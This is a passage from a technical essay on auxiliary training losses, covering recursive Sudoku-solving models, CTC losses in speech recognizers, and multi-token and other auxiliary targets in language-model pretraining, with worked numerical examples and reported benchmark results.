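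*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* also finds that voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points to TRM's score, and that accuracy fell to zero without the label identifying the puzzle. Scores on these puzzles therefore depend on much besides refinement.

### Should later rounds count for less?

TRM gives every round's loss the same weight. In *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion*, Qasim and Zhang (2025) found that, midway through training, the gradient from each round shrank about 300-fold from the first round to the sixteenth. They reasoned that late rounds add mostly noise, so they gave round t a weight proportional to 0.7^(t−1). The first round gets about 30 per cent of the total weight and the last gets less than 0.2 per cent.

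After 30,000 epochs, this version solved 78.6 per cent of the Sudoku test puzzles, compared with 85.1 per cent for equal weights. It trained in 6.6 hours instead of 10.6, but 6.5 points is a lot to pay for that. (A separate comparison of decay rates in the paper favours 0.7, but it uses accuracy on the training set.)

The decaying weights make the rounds' contributions more unequal, although the paper claims they roughly equalize them. The gradients already shrink 300-fold from the first round to the last, and the weights shrink more than a hundredfold as well, so the last round has a tiny fraction of the first round's influence. The test therefore doesn't support favouring early rounds or settle whether favouring late ones would help.

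### What the sequence of answers shows

The model's successive answers are readable, but they may not be a reliable record of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate states and described several strategies. In mazes, the model seemed to mark many possible paths and then remove the bad ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to try digits and backtrack, as a search program does. The researchers said they had no definitive account of the algorithm. To get an answer from a state partway through a round, they had to run the high-level module an extra time, so some of the pictures show answers that the model would not have produced at that point.

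Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked at the same kind of sequence and found that HRM usually doesn't refine its answer to a Sudoku puzzle gradually. On most puzzles, the loss drops quickly at first, stays level for many rounds, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The loss averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from round to round because these sudden drops happen at different times.

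They also found false fixed points, states where HRM settles on a wrong answer. In one example, the model reached the solution in one or two rounds when it started closer to the correct fixed point, but got stuck for many rounds or permanently when it started closer to the false one. Correct answers were not always stable either. On very easy puzzles, with only one row or even one cell blank, HRM often reached the solution and then changed it to a wrong answer, and sometimes it failed to fill in a single missing digit. It kept the right answer in only about 75 per cent of these puzzles. This instability also undermines the theorem behind the shortcut gradient, because the theorem assumes that the model stays at a solution once it finds one.

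Training on partly completed puzzles eliminated the failures on easy ones and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. A different remedy was to renumber the digits, for example by swapping every 3 with every 7, which leaves a puzzle's logic unchanged. Running HRM on nine renumbered copies and taking a vote raised accuracy to 73.2 per cent. Combining partly completed training puzzles, renumbering and votes among ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9 per cent. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, instead addressed the instability during training, by adding losses that push the state towards a stable equilibrium. Their model solved 93.7 per cent of the puzzles, although they changed several other things too.

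Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour resembles guessing more than reasoning. The long plateaus don't prove this, because a systematic search can also show no progress until it reaches the right branch. The renumbering result is more convincing, because a method that followed the logic of Sudoku would solve either all the renumbered copies of a puzzle or none of them, while HRM solves some and fails on others.

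Even a smooth sequence of drafts would not show how the network produced each new one. In TRM, each round passes both y and z to the next. y decodes to the current answer, but z does not decode to a sensible grid, so important computation could happen in z without appearing in any draft.

A stacked hourglass network feeds its heatmaps back into the features, but HRM and TRM do not feed the printed digits into the next round. A head decodes the digits from the state, and the next round receives the state, so changing a printed 5 to a 6 would not affect later rounds. To test whether later rounds use the draft, a researcher would have to change y itself, which holds 512 numbers for each cell, far more than needed to encode a choice among nine digits (about 3.2 bits).

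## Adding a CTC loss to a speech recognizer

In Sudoku and pose estimation, the training data give the location of every part of the answer, such as the cell for each digit or the point in the photograph for a left knee. A speech recognizer splits a recording into short frames, often a hundred per second, but the transcript used for training contains only the spoken words. It doesn't mark which frames hold the *c* of "cat" and which hold the *a*. Scoring a hidden layer on the transcript therefore requires a loss that works without this information.

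### Summing over alignments

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss introduced in 2006, adds up the probabilities of every possible alignment between the letters of a transcript and the audio frames. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter and for an extra symbol, the blank, meaning no letter. An alignment picks one symbol per frame. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into text. With a dash for the blank, both "cc-a-t" and "-caatt" become "cat". A blank between the two l's in "hello" keeps them from merging into "helo".

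The probability of a transcript Y given the audio X is

P(Y | X) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | X)

where the sum runs over all alignments A that turn into Y, and a_t is the symbol that A picks at frame t. The loss is −ln P(Y | X).

If a recording has two frames and its correct transcript is "a", three alignments produce that transcript: "aa", "a-" and "-a", where "-" is the blank. If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to *a* and 0.4 to the blank in each frame, "aa" has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the other two have 0.24 each. These add up to 0.84, so the loss is −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.174. The remaining 0.16 is the probability of two blanks, which give an empty transcript.

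A real recording has too many alignments to list, because their number grows exponentially with its length. The forward algorithm goes through the frames once and keeps a running total of the probability for each position in the transcript. In the example, the totals after one frame are 0.4 for a blank before the *a* and 0.6 for the *a*. In the second frame, an *a* can follow either, which gives (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.6, and a blank after the *a* gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The sum is again 0.84.

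Multiplying the frame probabilities assumes that, given the audio, the symbol in one frame is independent of the symbols in the others. If the network gives similar probabilities to "their" and "there" for a recording, CTC also gives some probability to "theie", because the probability of the last letter doesn't depend on which letter came before it.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame separately, can also miss the best transcript. If the example had 0.4 for *a* and 0.6 for the blank in each frame, greedy decoding would pick two blanks and output nothing, although "a" would have a total probability of 0.64. Komatsu, Fujita and colleagues note in *Better Intermediates Improve CTC Inference* (2022) that greedy decoding works well enough in most cases.

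### A CTC head beside an attention decoder

An attention-based recognizer does without the independence assumption. An encoder turns the frames into a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂ and so on. A decoder then writes the transcript one character at a time, taking into account the characters it has already written. Before it writes character u, it gives each encoder vector a weight and computes the weighted sum

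c_u = Σ_l a_{u,l} h_l

These weights act as an alignment between the text and the recording. While the decoder writes the *c* of "cat", the weights should be large for the frames in which the speaker pronounces it. But the formula doesn't force the weights to move forward through the recording, so the decoder can skip a phrase or go back to one it has already written. This freedom is useful in translation, where word order changes, but almost never in transcription.

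*Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning* (Kim, Hori and Watanabe, 2016) describes two problems with unconstrained attention. Noise easily corrupts the alignment, and on long recordings the decoder has trouble finding the right alignment early in training. Earlier researchers had restricted the attention weights to a narrow window of frames, but they had to choose the settings by hand for each dataset.

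Kim and colleagues instead attached a CTC head to the top of the encoder and trained the network on

L = λ · L_CTC + (1 − λ) · L_attention

With the CTC loss of 0.174 from the example, an attention loss of 0.5 and λ = 0.3, the total is 0.3 × 0.174 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.402. Since the two weights add up to one, raising λ also lowers the weight on the main loss. CTC alignments can only move forward through the transcript, so the CTC loss pushes the encoder to represent the letters in the order the speaker pronounced them. This gives the decoder a sequence that is easier to align with.

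They tested the method on the Wall Street Journal corpus (WSJ), in which people read newspaper text aloud, and on noisy speech recorded with a tablet in places such as cafés and buses. The table gives character error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the correct transcript's length.

| Training data | CTC alone | Attention alone | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
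|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ, 80 hours | 8.97 | 8.17 | 7.36 | 8.31 | 8.45 |
| WSJ, 15 hours | 20.34 | 17.01 | 14.53 | 16.24 | 21.30 |
| Noisy speech, 18 hours | 48.79 | 47.58 | 44.99 | 46.49 | 48.34 |

A recognizer trained with a CTC weight of 0.2 beat those trained with only CTC or only attention on all three datasets, but raising the weight to 0.8 made it worse than attention alone on all three.

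These results only partly support the explanation about alignment. If CTC mainly protected the decoder from noise, the gain should have been largest for noisy speech. Instead, the error for noisy speech fell by 5.4 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for 15 hours of clean speech. Kim and colleagues suggest that CTC may also have improved generalization, and say this needs more experiments. Their plots of the attention weights for one noisy recording are more direct evidence about alignment, although they picked that recording by hand. The jointly trained network had learned the right alignment by the fifth pass through the training data, while the attention-only network still hadn't by the ninth.

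The CTC head can also help after training. *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Hori, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) uses it to choose among candidate transcripts. The decoder runs a beam search, which keeps the 20 best partial transcripts at each step, and scores each one by λ log P_CTC + (1 − λ) log P_attention. The two scores are hard to combine during the search because attention proceeds character by character and CTC frame by frame. The decoder can search with attention alone and then rescore the complete candidates. Alternatively, it can compute the total CTC probability of all transcripts that begin with a given partial one, which makes both scores available at every step. The second method worked slightly better.

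On Mandarin telephone calls, joint training lowered the character error rate from 37.8 to 36.6 per cent, and joint decoding lowered it further to 33.9. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from using the CTC head's predictions at test time. On three sets of Japanese lectures, joint training and joint decoding contributed about equally. Although no later layer takes the head's output as input, the search in joint decoding uses it. Removing the head after training would therefore lose the gain from joint decoding, whereas GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers can be removed without affecting its predictions.

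The best λ varies. Hori and colleagues used 0.1 for Japanese and 0.5 for Mandarin, and several later systems settled on 0.3.

### A CTC loss halfway up the encoder

Lee and Watanabe (2021), in *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, moved the auxiliary loss down to the middle layer of the encoder. Their recognizer has no attention decoder, so both losses are CTC on the same transcript, which is deep supervision in the strict sense. The middle loss has a weight of 0.3 and the final loss 0.7. Recognition doesn't use the middle prediction, so the auxiliary loss doesn't slow it down.

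The experiments used Transformers, whose layers let each frame use information from all the others, and a Conformer, which adds convolutions to the Transformer. The table gives word error rates on WSJ and character error rates on AISHELL-1, which contains 170 hours of Mandarin speech.

| Encoder | WSJ, final loss only | WSJ, with middle loss | AISHELL-1, final loss only | AISHELL-1, with middle loss |
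|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer Transformer | 16.5 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 24-layer Transformer | 13.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 48-layer Transformer | 13.8 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 12-layer Conformer | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

On WSJ, adding the loss helped slightly more than doubling the number of Transformer layers from 12 to 24. The gains on AISHELL-1 were much smaller. The paper's main reported error rates, 9.9 per cent on WSJ and 5.2 per cent on AISHELL-1, also rely on stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers during training.

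The exact position of the loss has a fairly small effect. In the 24-layer Transformer, the WSJ error was 12.4 per cent with one loss at layer 12, 12.9 per cent with one at layer 6, and 12.0 per cent with three losses. In the 48-layer network, seven losses improved the result on one WSJ evaluation set and worsened it on the other.

Lee and Watanabe also tried using only one loss at each training step, choosing the middle one 30 per cent of the time. On average this is the same objective, but the 12-layer network's error was 15.0 per cent instead of 13.6. They argue that a step with only the middle loss can make the network lose features the final layer needs.

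A single linear layer works as the head here, although simple heads lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' image classifiers. The difference probably comes from the shape of the encoder. A Transformer encoder keeps one vector of the same size for each frame at every layer, rather than downsampling, so the same linear layer can process the output of both a middle layer and the top layer.

This also makes it possible to remove the network's upper layers after training. Lee, Kang and Watanabe (2021), in *Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC*, found that a loss at layer 12 of 24 made that layer's output much more similar to the final layer's. A phone with little computing power could then skip the upper layers without any retraining. They put losses at layers 6 and 12, gave these and the final loss equal weight, and added stochastic depth. The bottom 12 layers alone were about as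 accurate as a 12-layer network trained separately with the same two methods, and the full network lost almost no accuracy. On a graphics processor, removing layers made recognition up to 2.5 times as fast and raised the word error rate by a relative 18 per cent.

A single middle loss with a weight of 0.3 was enough to improve the full network, but the shortened versions were much worse.

### Feeding the draft transcript back in

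Nozaki and Komatsu (2021), in *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR*, turned the intermediate transcript into a pass-through intermediate, a method called self-conditioned CTC. Their 18-layer encoder makes a draft after layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. A linear layer converts the draft's probabilities, Z, back into one vector per frame, and the network adds these to its ordinary features, X:

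next input = LayerNorm(X) + Linear(Z)

LayerNorm rescales the features to a standard range. The feedback helps offset CTC's independence assumption. The last layer still picks a symbol for each frame separately, but when a frame could be *r* or *e*, the layer now has a draft with an *i* before that frame.

On TED-LIUM2, a set of English talks, plain CTC had a word error rate of 12.2 per cent. Adding intermediate losses lowered it to 10.1, and adding feedback, which passes the intermediate predictions to later layers, lowered it to 9.4. On WSJ the figures were 14.9, 12.7 and 11.9. The losses accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain on both datasets. On AISHELL-1, feedback accounted for a little under half of the gain. An attention-based recognizer with beam search did slightly better on TED-LIUM2, at 9.2 per cent, but took more than 130 times as long.

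Nozaki and Komatsu show the network's intermediate predictions for one sentence. The word "panoramic" appears as "prnic" after layer 6, "paenranic" after layer 9, "panonic" after layer 12, "panoronic" after layer 15, and correctly at the end. This improvement isn't strong evidence that later layers use the earlier predictions. A network that didn't feed its predictions back to later layers would probably also predict better at deeper layers, because those layers have processed the audio further.

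Komatsu and colleagues ran a better test by replacing the drafts with the correct transcript. The word error rate fell from 7.8 to 5.4 per cent on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent on the easier one. The later layers therefore use the draft, but they don't simply copy it, or the error rate would have dropped to almost zero. The remaining errors show that the other features sometimes outweigh the draft.

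The same dependence provides an easy way to improve recognition. Komatsu and colleagues ran the recognizer once, then used its final transcript as the draft for a second run, which lowered the error on the harder set from 7.8 to 7.3 per cent. Third and later runs added little.

A network that uses its draft transcripts can also repeat their mistakes. Nakagome, Komatsu and colleagues (2022), in *InterAug*, tried to prevent this by adding errors to the drafts during training. They replaced some symbols with blanks, replaced some blanks with the likeliest other symbol, or drew every symbol at random from the predicted probabilities. The later losses were still computed against the correct transcript, so the network had to learn to correct the errors. Random draws worked best, and with 100 hours of training data they lowered the error on the harder LibriSpeech set from 21.3 to 20.3 per cent.

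Nakagome and colleagues also found that masking short stretches of the draft during training lowered the error to 20.9 per cent, whereas masking the ordinary features in the same way raised it to 26.2, worse than plain CTC's 23.7. The features contain information about the sound that the draft lacks, so the network can work briefly without the draft but not without the features. Training on masked drafts probably also makes the later layers depend less on the draft, which helps accuracy but would make the draft a poorer guide to how the network reached its final transcript.

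### Other targets at other depths

A lower layer can also have a simpler target than the full transcript. Krishna, Toshniwal and Livescu (2018), in *Hierarchical Multitask Learning for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, trained a five-layer network to output word pieces, which are common strings of letters. They added a second CTC loss on phones, the individual sounds of speech, with labels from a pronunciation dictionary. With 300 hours of telephone conversations as training data, adding the phone loss at layer 3 reduced the word error rate on the test set from 27.7 to 24.7 per cent.

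They then moved the phone loss from layer to layer. On the development set, where the network without it had a word error rate of 25.5 per cent, the results were:

| Layer with the phone loss | Word error rate (%) | Phone error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 13.2 |

The best layer for recognizing words was not the best for producing accurate phones. Word errors were lowest with a weight of 0.3 on the phone loss, while phone errors were lowest with a weight of 0.9. A designer who wants a reliable intermediate output may therefore have to give up some accuracy in the final output, even when adding the auxiliary loss improves both.

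The first layer was the only place where the phone loss didn't help with recognizing words. Krishna and colleagues point out that choosing a layer by checking where an ordinary recognizer already represents phones would therefore have been misleading. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of a different CTC recognizer, trained only on text, was the most useful for classifying phones.

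The phone loss helped most when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the data, the network converged only with the phone loss, whichever layer it was applied to, and the word error rate was still at least 44%. With half the data, the best network with a phone loss nearly matched the network trained without one on all the data.

The choice of units depends on the language, and some languages lack a convenient pronunciation dictionary. *Alternate Intermediate Conditioning with Syllable-level and Character-level Targets for Japanese ASR* (2022) describes a self-conditioned encoder that makes a prediction every three blocks, alternating between syllables and written characters.

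Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Massively Multilingual ASR with Auxiliary CTC Objectives*, used the name of the language as a target. They trained one recognizer on 102 languages, with 7 to 10 hours of speech in each. When all five intermediate heads predicted text, the error rate was 38.8 per cent, counting characters in languages written without spaces and words in the rest. When the first head predicted the language instead, the error rate fell to 36.1 per cent. Oddly, the recognizer identified the language correctly about 95.4 per cent of the time in both cases.

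The way CTC merges symbols may explain some of this. In one version, Chen and colleagues repeated the language label once for every word piece in the transcript. CTC merges repeated symbols unless a blank separates them, so to output the label four times for a transcript of four word pieces, the network has to find each piece in the audio. This teaches it to divide up the speech as well as recognize the language. When all five heads used the repeated label, the error rate was 35.8 per cent, compared with 37.2 for a single label. When only the first head predicted the language, repeating the label made almost no difference.

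For individual languages, identification accuracy and transcript quality did not always rise and fall together. Adding the language target to the Conformer reduced the accuracy of identifying Swedish from 95.3 to 75.9 per cent, and the character error rate for Swedish rose from 11.7 to 15.7. For Umbundu, a language of Angola, identification accuracy fell further, from 91.7 to 60.0 per cent, but the character error rate also fell, from 23.7 to 22.4.

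Dialect targets gave less consistent results. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Low-resource speech recognition and dialect identification of Irish in a multi-task framework*, trained recognizers to transcribe Irish and name the speaker's dialect. With no intermediate targets, the word error rate was 18.9 per cent. Dialect targets at layers 3, 6 and 9 lowered it to 16.6, but a dialect target at layer 3 alone raised it to 19.4. The version with the lowest word error rate was slightly worse at naming the dialect than the one with no intermediate targets. A recognizer with the same encoder, trained only to transcribe and with text as its intermediate target, had a lower word error rate than any of these, at 15.8 per cent.

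Sometimes the auxiliary label is useful in itself. In *A New Benchmark of Aphasia Speech Recognition and Detection*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained layer 6 of a recognizer to predict whether the speaker had aphasia, a disorder that affects the ability to use language. A majority vote over the predictions for each speaker's sentences was right for 97.3 per cent of speakers. Adding this task barely changed the word error rate, which went from 22.2 to 22.1 per cent.

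### Larger datasets and pretrained features

Intermediate CTC helps most in recognizers that have only a CTC output and learn entirely from transcribed speech. More transcribed speech doesn't necessarily remove the benefit. In Komatsu and colleagues' experiments, intermediate losses without feedback cut the error on the harder LibriSpeech set by about 15 per cent with both 100 and 960 hours of training data.

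The benefit was much smaller in Chen and colleagues' recognizer, which has an attention decoder and takes its input features from a network pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech. Self-conditioning on text lowered its character error rate only from 13.9 to 13.7 per cent. An attention decoder already takes earlier words into account, so a draft helps it less. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in early drafts may even hinder it.

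Researchers were still using self-conditioned CTC in 2025, including in recognizers that model the dependence between words in other ways. *Improving Transducer-Based Spoken Language Understanding with Self-Conditioned CTC and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) adds it after every other Conformer layer of a transducer. A transducer is a type of recognizer that aligns text with audio as CTC does but bases each output on the earlier ones.

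## Choosing auxiliary targets for language-model pretraining

The auxiliary targets for a speech recognizer come from transcripts, pronunciation dictionaries or notes about the speaker. A language model learns mostly from raw text, which has no labels, so its designers have to make auxiliary targets from the text itself. Making them takes almost no effort, and the main difficulty is choosing a target that helps.

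A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a stack of Transformer layers called the trunk produces a vector, and an output head turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The main loss is usually the cross-entropy of the actual next token. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training and uses a large amount of general text.

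A useful auxiliary target is hard enough that the trunk can't predict it using a shortcut or features it already has. It is also close enough to the main task that the new features help with it, and predictable enough that its gradient isn't mostly noise. Next-sentence prediction turned out to be too easy, and predicting exact words several positions ahead may be too hard, at least for small models.

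### Next-sentence prediction

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT in 2018. They hid some of the tokens in each passage and trained the network to restore them from the text on both sides. They also wanted BERT to learn how sentences relate to each other, because many tasks, such as judging whether a passage answers a question, depend on this.

During pretraining, BERT read two passages of text at a time. In half of the pairs, the second passage followed the first in the source text, and in the other half it came from a random place in the training data. A small auxiliary head predicted which kind of pair it was, and its loss was added to the main loss. Without this auxiliary loss, accuracy fell from 88.4 to 84.9 per cent on a task that tests whether a sentence answers a question, but only from 84.4 to 83.9 per cent on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another.

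A year later, in *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook retrained BERT more carefully and found that it did slightly better without next-sentence prediction. When they dropped this loss and filled each input with continuous text, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 84.7 per cent on MNLI and from 64.2 to 64.8 per cent on RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams. They suspected that when the BERT team tested removing the loss, it kept training the network on pairs of separate stretches of text, a format of little use without the loss.

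*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why networks learned so little from next-sentence prediction. A random stretch of text is usually on a different topic, so the head can detect it by comparing topics, and the network already learns about topics from filling in gaps. Lan and colleagues replaced this target with sentence-order prediction. They always used two consecutive stretches from one document, swapped them half the time, and trained the head to detect the swap. Both stretches have the same topic, so detecting the swap requires learning something about how a text develops.

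A network trained on next-sentence prediction scored only 52.0 per cent on sentence-order prediction, where guessing gets 50. A network trained on sentence-order prediction scored 78.9 per cent on next-sentence prediction without being trained on it. The average score on other tasks was 79.0 with no sentence-level target, 79.2 with next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with sentence-order prediction, so the harder target was better by only about one point. Either target also supplies at most one bit per pair of text segments, whereas the main loss uses many tokens in each segment.

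### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction (MTP) adds a target at every position. After "the" in "the cat sat on the mat", the ordinary output head has to predict "cat", and three extra heads have to predict "sat", "on" and "the". The loss is

L = L_next + λ · (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ

where K is the number of extra heads and Lₖ is the cross-entropy for the token k places after the next one. The hope is that the trunk will represent where a sentence is going. A model that only ever predicts the next token can often do well from local patterns, such as a verb following a noun.

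*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) uses parallel heads. Each head is one Transformer layer on top of the shared trunk, and all of them share the final matrix that turns vectors into token probabilities. Because the heads predict separately, they have the same weakness as CTC. If "I live in" could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the second head's prediction doesn't depend on which first word is chosen, so the heads together may produce "New Angeles".

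The Chinese AI company DeepSeek avoided this in DeepSeek-V3 by chaining the extra predictors. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), each module joins the vector from the previous stage to the embedding (the input vector) of the next token, and passes the result through its own linear layer and Transformer layer. The module that predicts the second word can therefore use the first word, such as "New" or "Los", in its prediction. That first word comes from the text during training and from the model's own output during generation.

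DeepSeek-V3 has only one such module, so it predicts two tokens at each position. DeepSeek gave the extra loss a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion, so the main loss dominated near the end of training.

### Using the extra heads to write faster

The extra heads are side heads, which designers can delete after pretraining or keep to speed up text generation, much as joint decoding keeps a speech recognizer's CTC head. A language model normally runs all its layers once for every token it generates. In speculative decoding, the extra heads draft a few tokens with little compute, and the full model then checks the whole draft in one run.

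Suppose that, in a vocabulary of three tokens, the draft head gives the next token probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the main head, having read all the preceding text, gives q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The algorithm accepts a drafted token with probability q/p, or always if q is larger than p. It always accepts the first token, accepts the second two-thirds of the time and accepts the third half of the time, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. After a rejection, the algorithm picks a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under q than under p, which here means the first token. The first token is then produced with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the same as in q. Drafting therefore changes the speed of generation but not the probabilities of the text.

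The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports an acceptance rate of 85 to 90 per cent for the second token and text generation 1.8 times as fast. These figures are consistent, since each run of the full model then produces 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average and drafting takes some time. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports an acceptance rate of 80 to 90 per cent in practice. It adds that drafting slightly reduces throughput, the total output of a machine serving many users, although each user gets an answer sooner.

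Using one module to draft several tokens works less well because it was never trained to build on its own drafts. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained with three MTP layers that share weights, so its draft model takes no more memory than DeepSeek's. The paper reports that this raised the average accepted length to 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, when both models drafted in four steps on a private set of prompts.

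GLM-5's developers report training it with MTP. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, also lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2-Flash and the MiniMax-M2 series among the 2026 models that use it. He reports that DeepSeek has since replaced MTP in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a drafter trained after pretraining. If separate drafters become good enough, the case for MTP in pretraining will depend on whether it improves the model itself.

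### Does it make the model better?

In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues reported that their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 per cent more problems on HumanEval and 17 per cent more on MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, than a comparable model trained only to predict the next token. The gains on summarization were small. After training on 200 billion tokens, models that predicted four tokens scored 0.68 points above the next-token baseline of 33.77 on a measure of words shared with a reference summary. After 500 billion tokens, the gain was 0.41 points.

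The same experiments showed that MTP made small models worse at code and began to help somewhere between one and three billion parameters. Predicting eight tokens was worse for code than predicting four. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) conclude from these results in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting the exact future tokens is too hard a target. When they trained a tiny model with 16 prediction heads, the loss was higher and fell more slowly for each token further ahead.

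They then trained models with 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the model with parallel heads beat the ordinary model on only two of nine general benchmarks, so size alone didn't fix the problem. After further training on code, it matched the ordinary model on HumanEval and was slightly ahead on MBPP. But to keep the total number of parameters equal, they removed three layers from the MTP model's trunk to make room for its heads. This makes the comparison fair in terms of training budget but puts the finished model at a disadvantage, because it loses its extra heads and is left with a shallower trunk.

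*KORMo* (2025) reports a test run before deciding how to train an open Korean-English model. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens, averaged 43.38 per cent over nine benchmark scores with ordinary training and 41.35 per cent with a DeepSeek-style multi-token prediction (MTP) loss. With MTP, accuracy on easy science questions dropped from 65.2 to 49.1 per cent. The MTP model did better on some question-answering tests, and the paper suggests that MTP gave a stronger signal for reasoning and recall.

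I̶t̶ is difficult to believe this explanation.

One of those tests has four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and the scores were 23.0 and 27.6 per cent. Two of the nine scores also come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned less can do better on it. Without those two, the gap between ordinary training and MTP grows from 2.0 to 4.7 points. The team chose ordinary training for the final model.

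### Easier targets: order and summaries

Zuhri and colleagues propose token-order prediction, in which an extra head scores the whole vocabulary by how soon each token will next appear, instead of predicting the token at each distance. With a window of W tokens, a token that next appears d places ahead gets a target score of W − d, and tokens that don't appear in the window get no score. A softmax turns these target scores into weights, and the loss is the cross-entropy between these weights and the softmax of the head's scores.

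If the window is four tokens and the text continues "cat sat on mats", the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A head that predicts "sat" before "cat" still gets partial credit. The experiments used a window as long as the whole input, but the weights shrink so fast that the first four distinct tokens get about 98 per cent of the total at any window size. In practice, this target also concerns the next few words, and most of the weight is on the next one, which keeps the target close to the main task.

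The 7-billion-parameter model trained with this loss beat the ordinarily trained model on seven of the nine general benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 30.9 per cent, compared with 24.3 for ordinary training and 23.4 for parallel heads. Results on code and mathematics were mixed, with a clear gain on MBPP and small losses on HumanEval and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The method adds one matrix and no Transformer layers, though the matrix is sizeable when the vocabulary is large.

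Another way to make the target easier is to have the model predict a summary of the upcoming text. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) describes two versions that Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues proposed. In one, the model predicts which words will appear, regardless of order. In the other, it predicts features from a second language model that reads the text from right to left. These features can leave out unpredictable details of wording, but they require training the second model first.

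Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, avoid the second model by making the network predict its own hidden vectors at later positions, taken from a layer two-thirds of the way up. A stop-gradient on the later vectors prevents the network from lowering the loss by adjusting the target to suit the prediction. They compared this target with the others in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, averaging over several training runs:

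| Auxiliary target | General benchmarks | Countdown | Python exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.43 | 46.4 | 11.39 |
| Next tokens, parallel heads | 39.31 | 51.4 | 13.22 |
| Next tokens, sequential modules | 35.81 | 55.4 | 2.47 |
| Future summaries | 40.25 | 34.9 | 15.62 |
| The network's own later vectors | 40.30 | 54.0 | 16.42 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and a bad first step can make the target unreachable. Most of the extra losses improved performance on this task, and the models trained with MTP could more often still reach the target after their first step. This is fairly direct evidence that training a model to look ahead can teach it some planning. However, none of the targets in the table improved scores on the general benchmarks, and both kinds of token prediction lowered them, even though those models trained on over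 11 per cent more text.

The figure for future summaries on Countdown is an average of three very different runs, at 39.2, 17.7 and 47.7 per cent, so it is better evidence of instability than of how good the target is. The collapse of sequential modules on Python is also suspicious. Zuhri and colleagues saw a similar collapse in mathematics, where their DeepSeek-style model with 7 billion parameters solved 7.5 per cent of a set of school problems and the ordinary model solved 53.5 per cent. Teoh's DeepSeek-style models had no such collapse. Czinczoll and colleagues say that their versions of the earlier methods differ from the published designs, and implementation details probably explain part of the disagreement.

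### Splitting the gradient in two

Teoh argues in a single-author preprint from October 2026 that the MTP loss contains one part that helps and another that is mostly noise.

Return to the example with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the extra head and q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from the main head, both for the same position. Suppose the text actually continues with the second token, so the label is y = (0, 1, 0). The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the extra head's scores is p − y, and adding and subtracting q splits it exactly:

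p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

(0.5, −0.7, 0.2) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) + (0.7, −0.8, 0.1)

The first part, p − q, is the gradient of a self-distillation loss, which trains the extra head to match the main head's prediction. This loss has the same form as the agreement loss that Sun and colleagues used between image classifiers, with a stop-gradient on the main head. The remaining part, q − y, is the residual, which measures how far the main head's prediction was from the label.

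Training moves against the gradient, so in this example the self-distillation part raises the score of the first token, to which the main head gives more probability, and the residual raises the score of the second, which happened to occur. The residual is more than four times as long, so it outweighs the self-distillation part.

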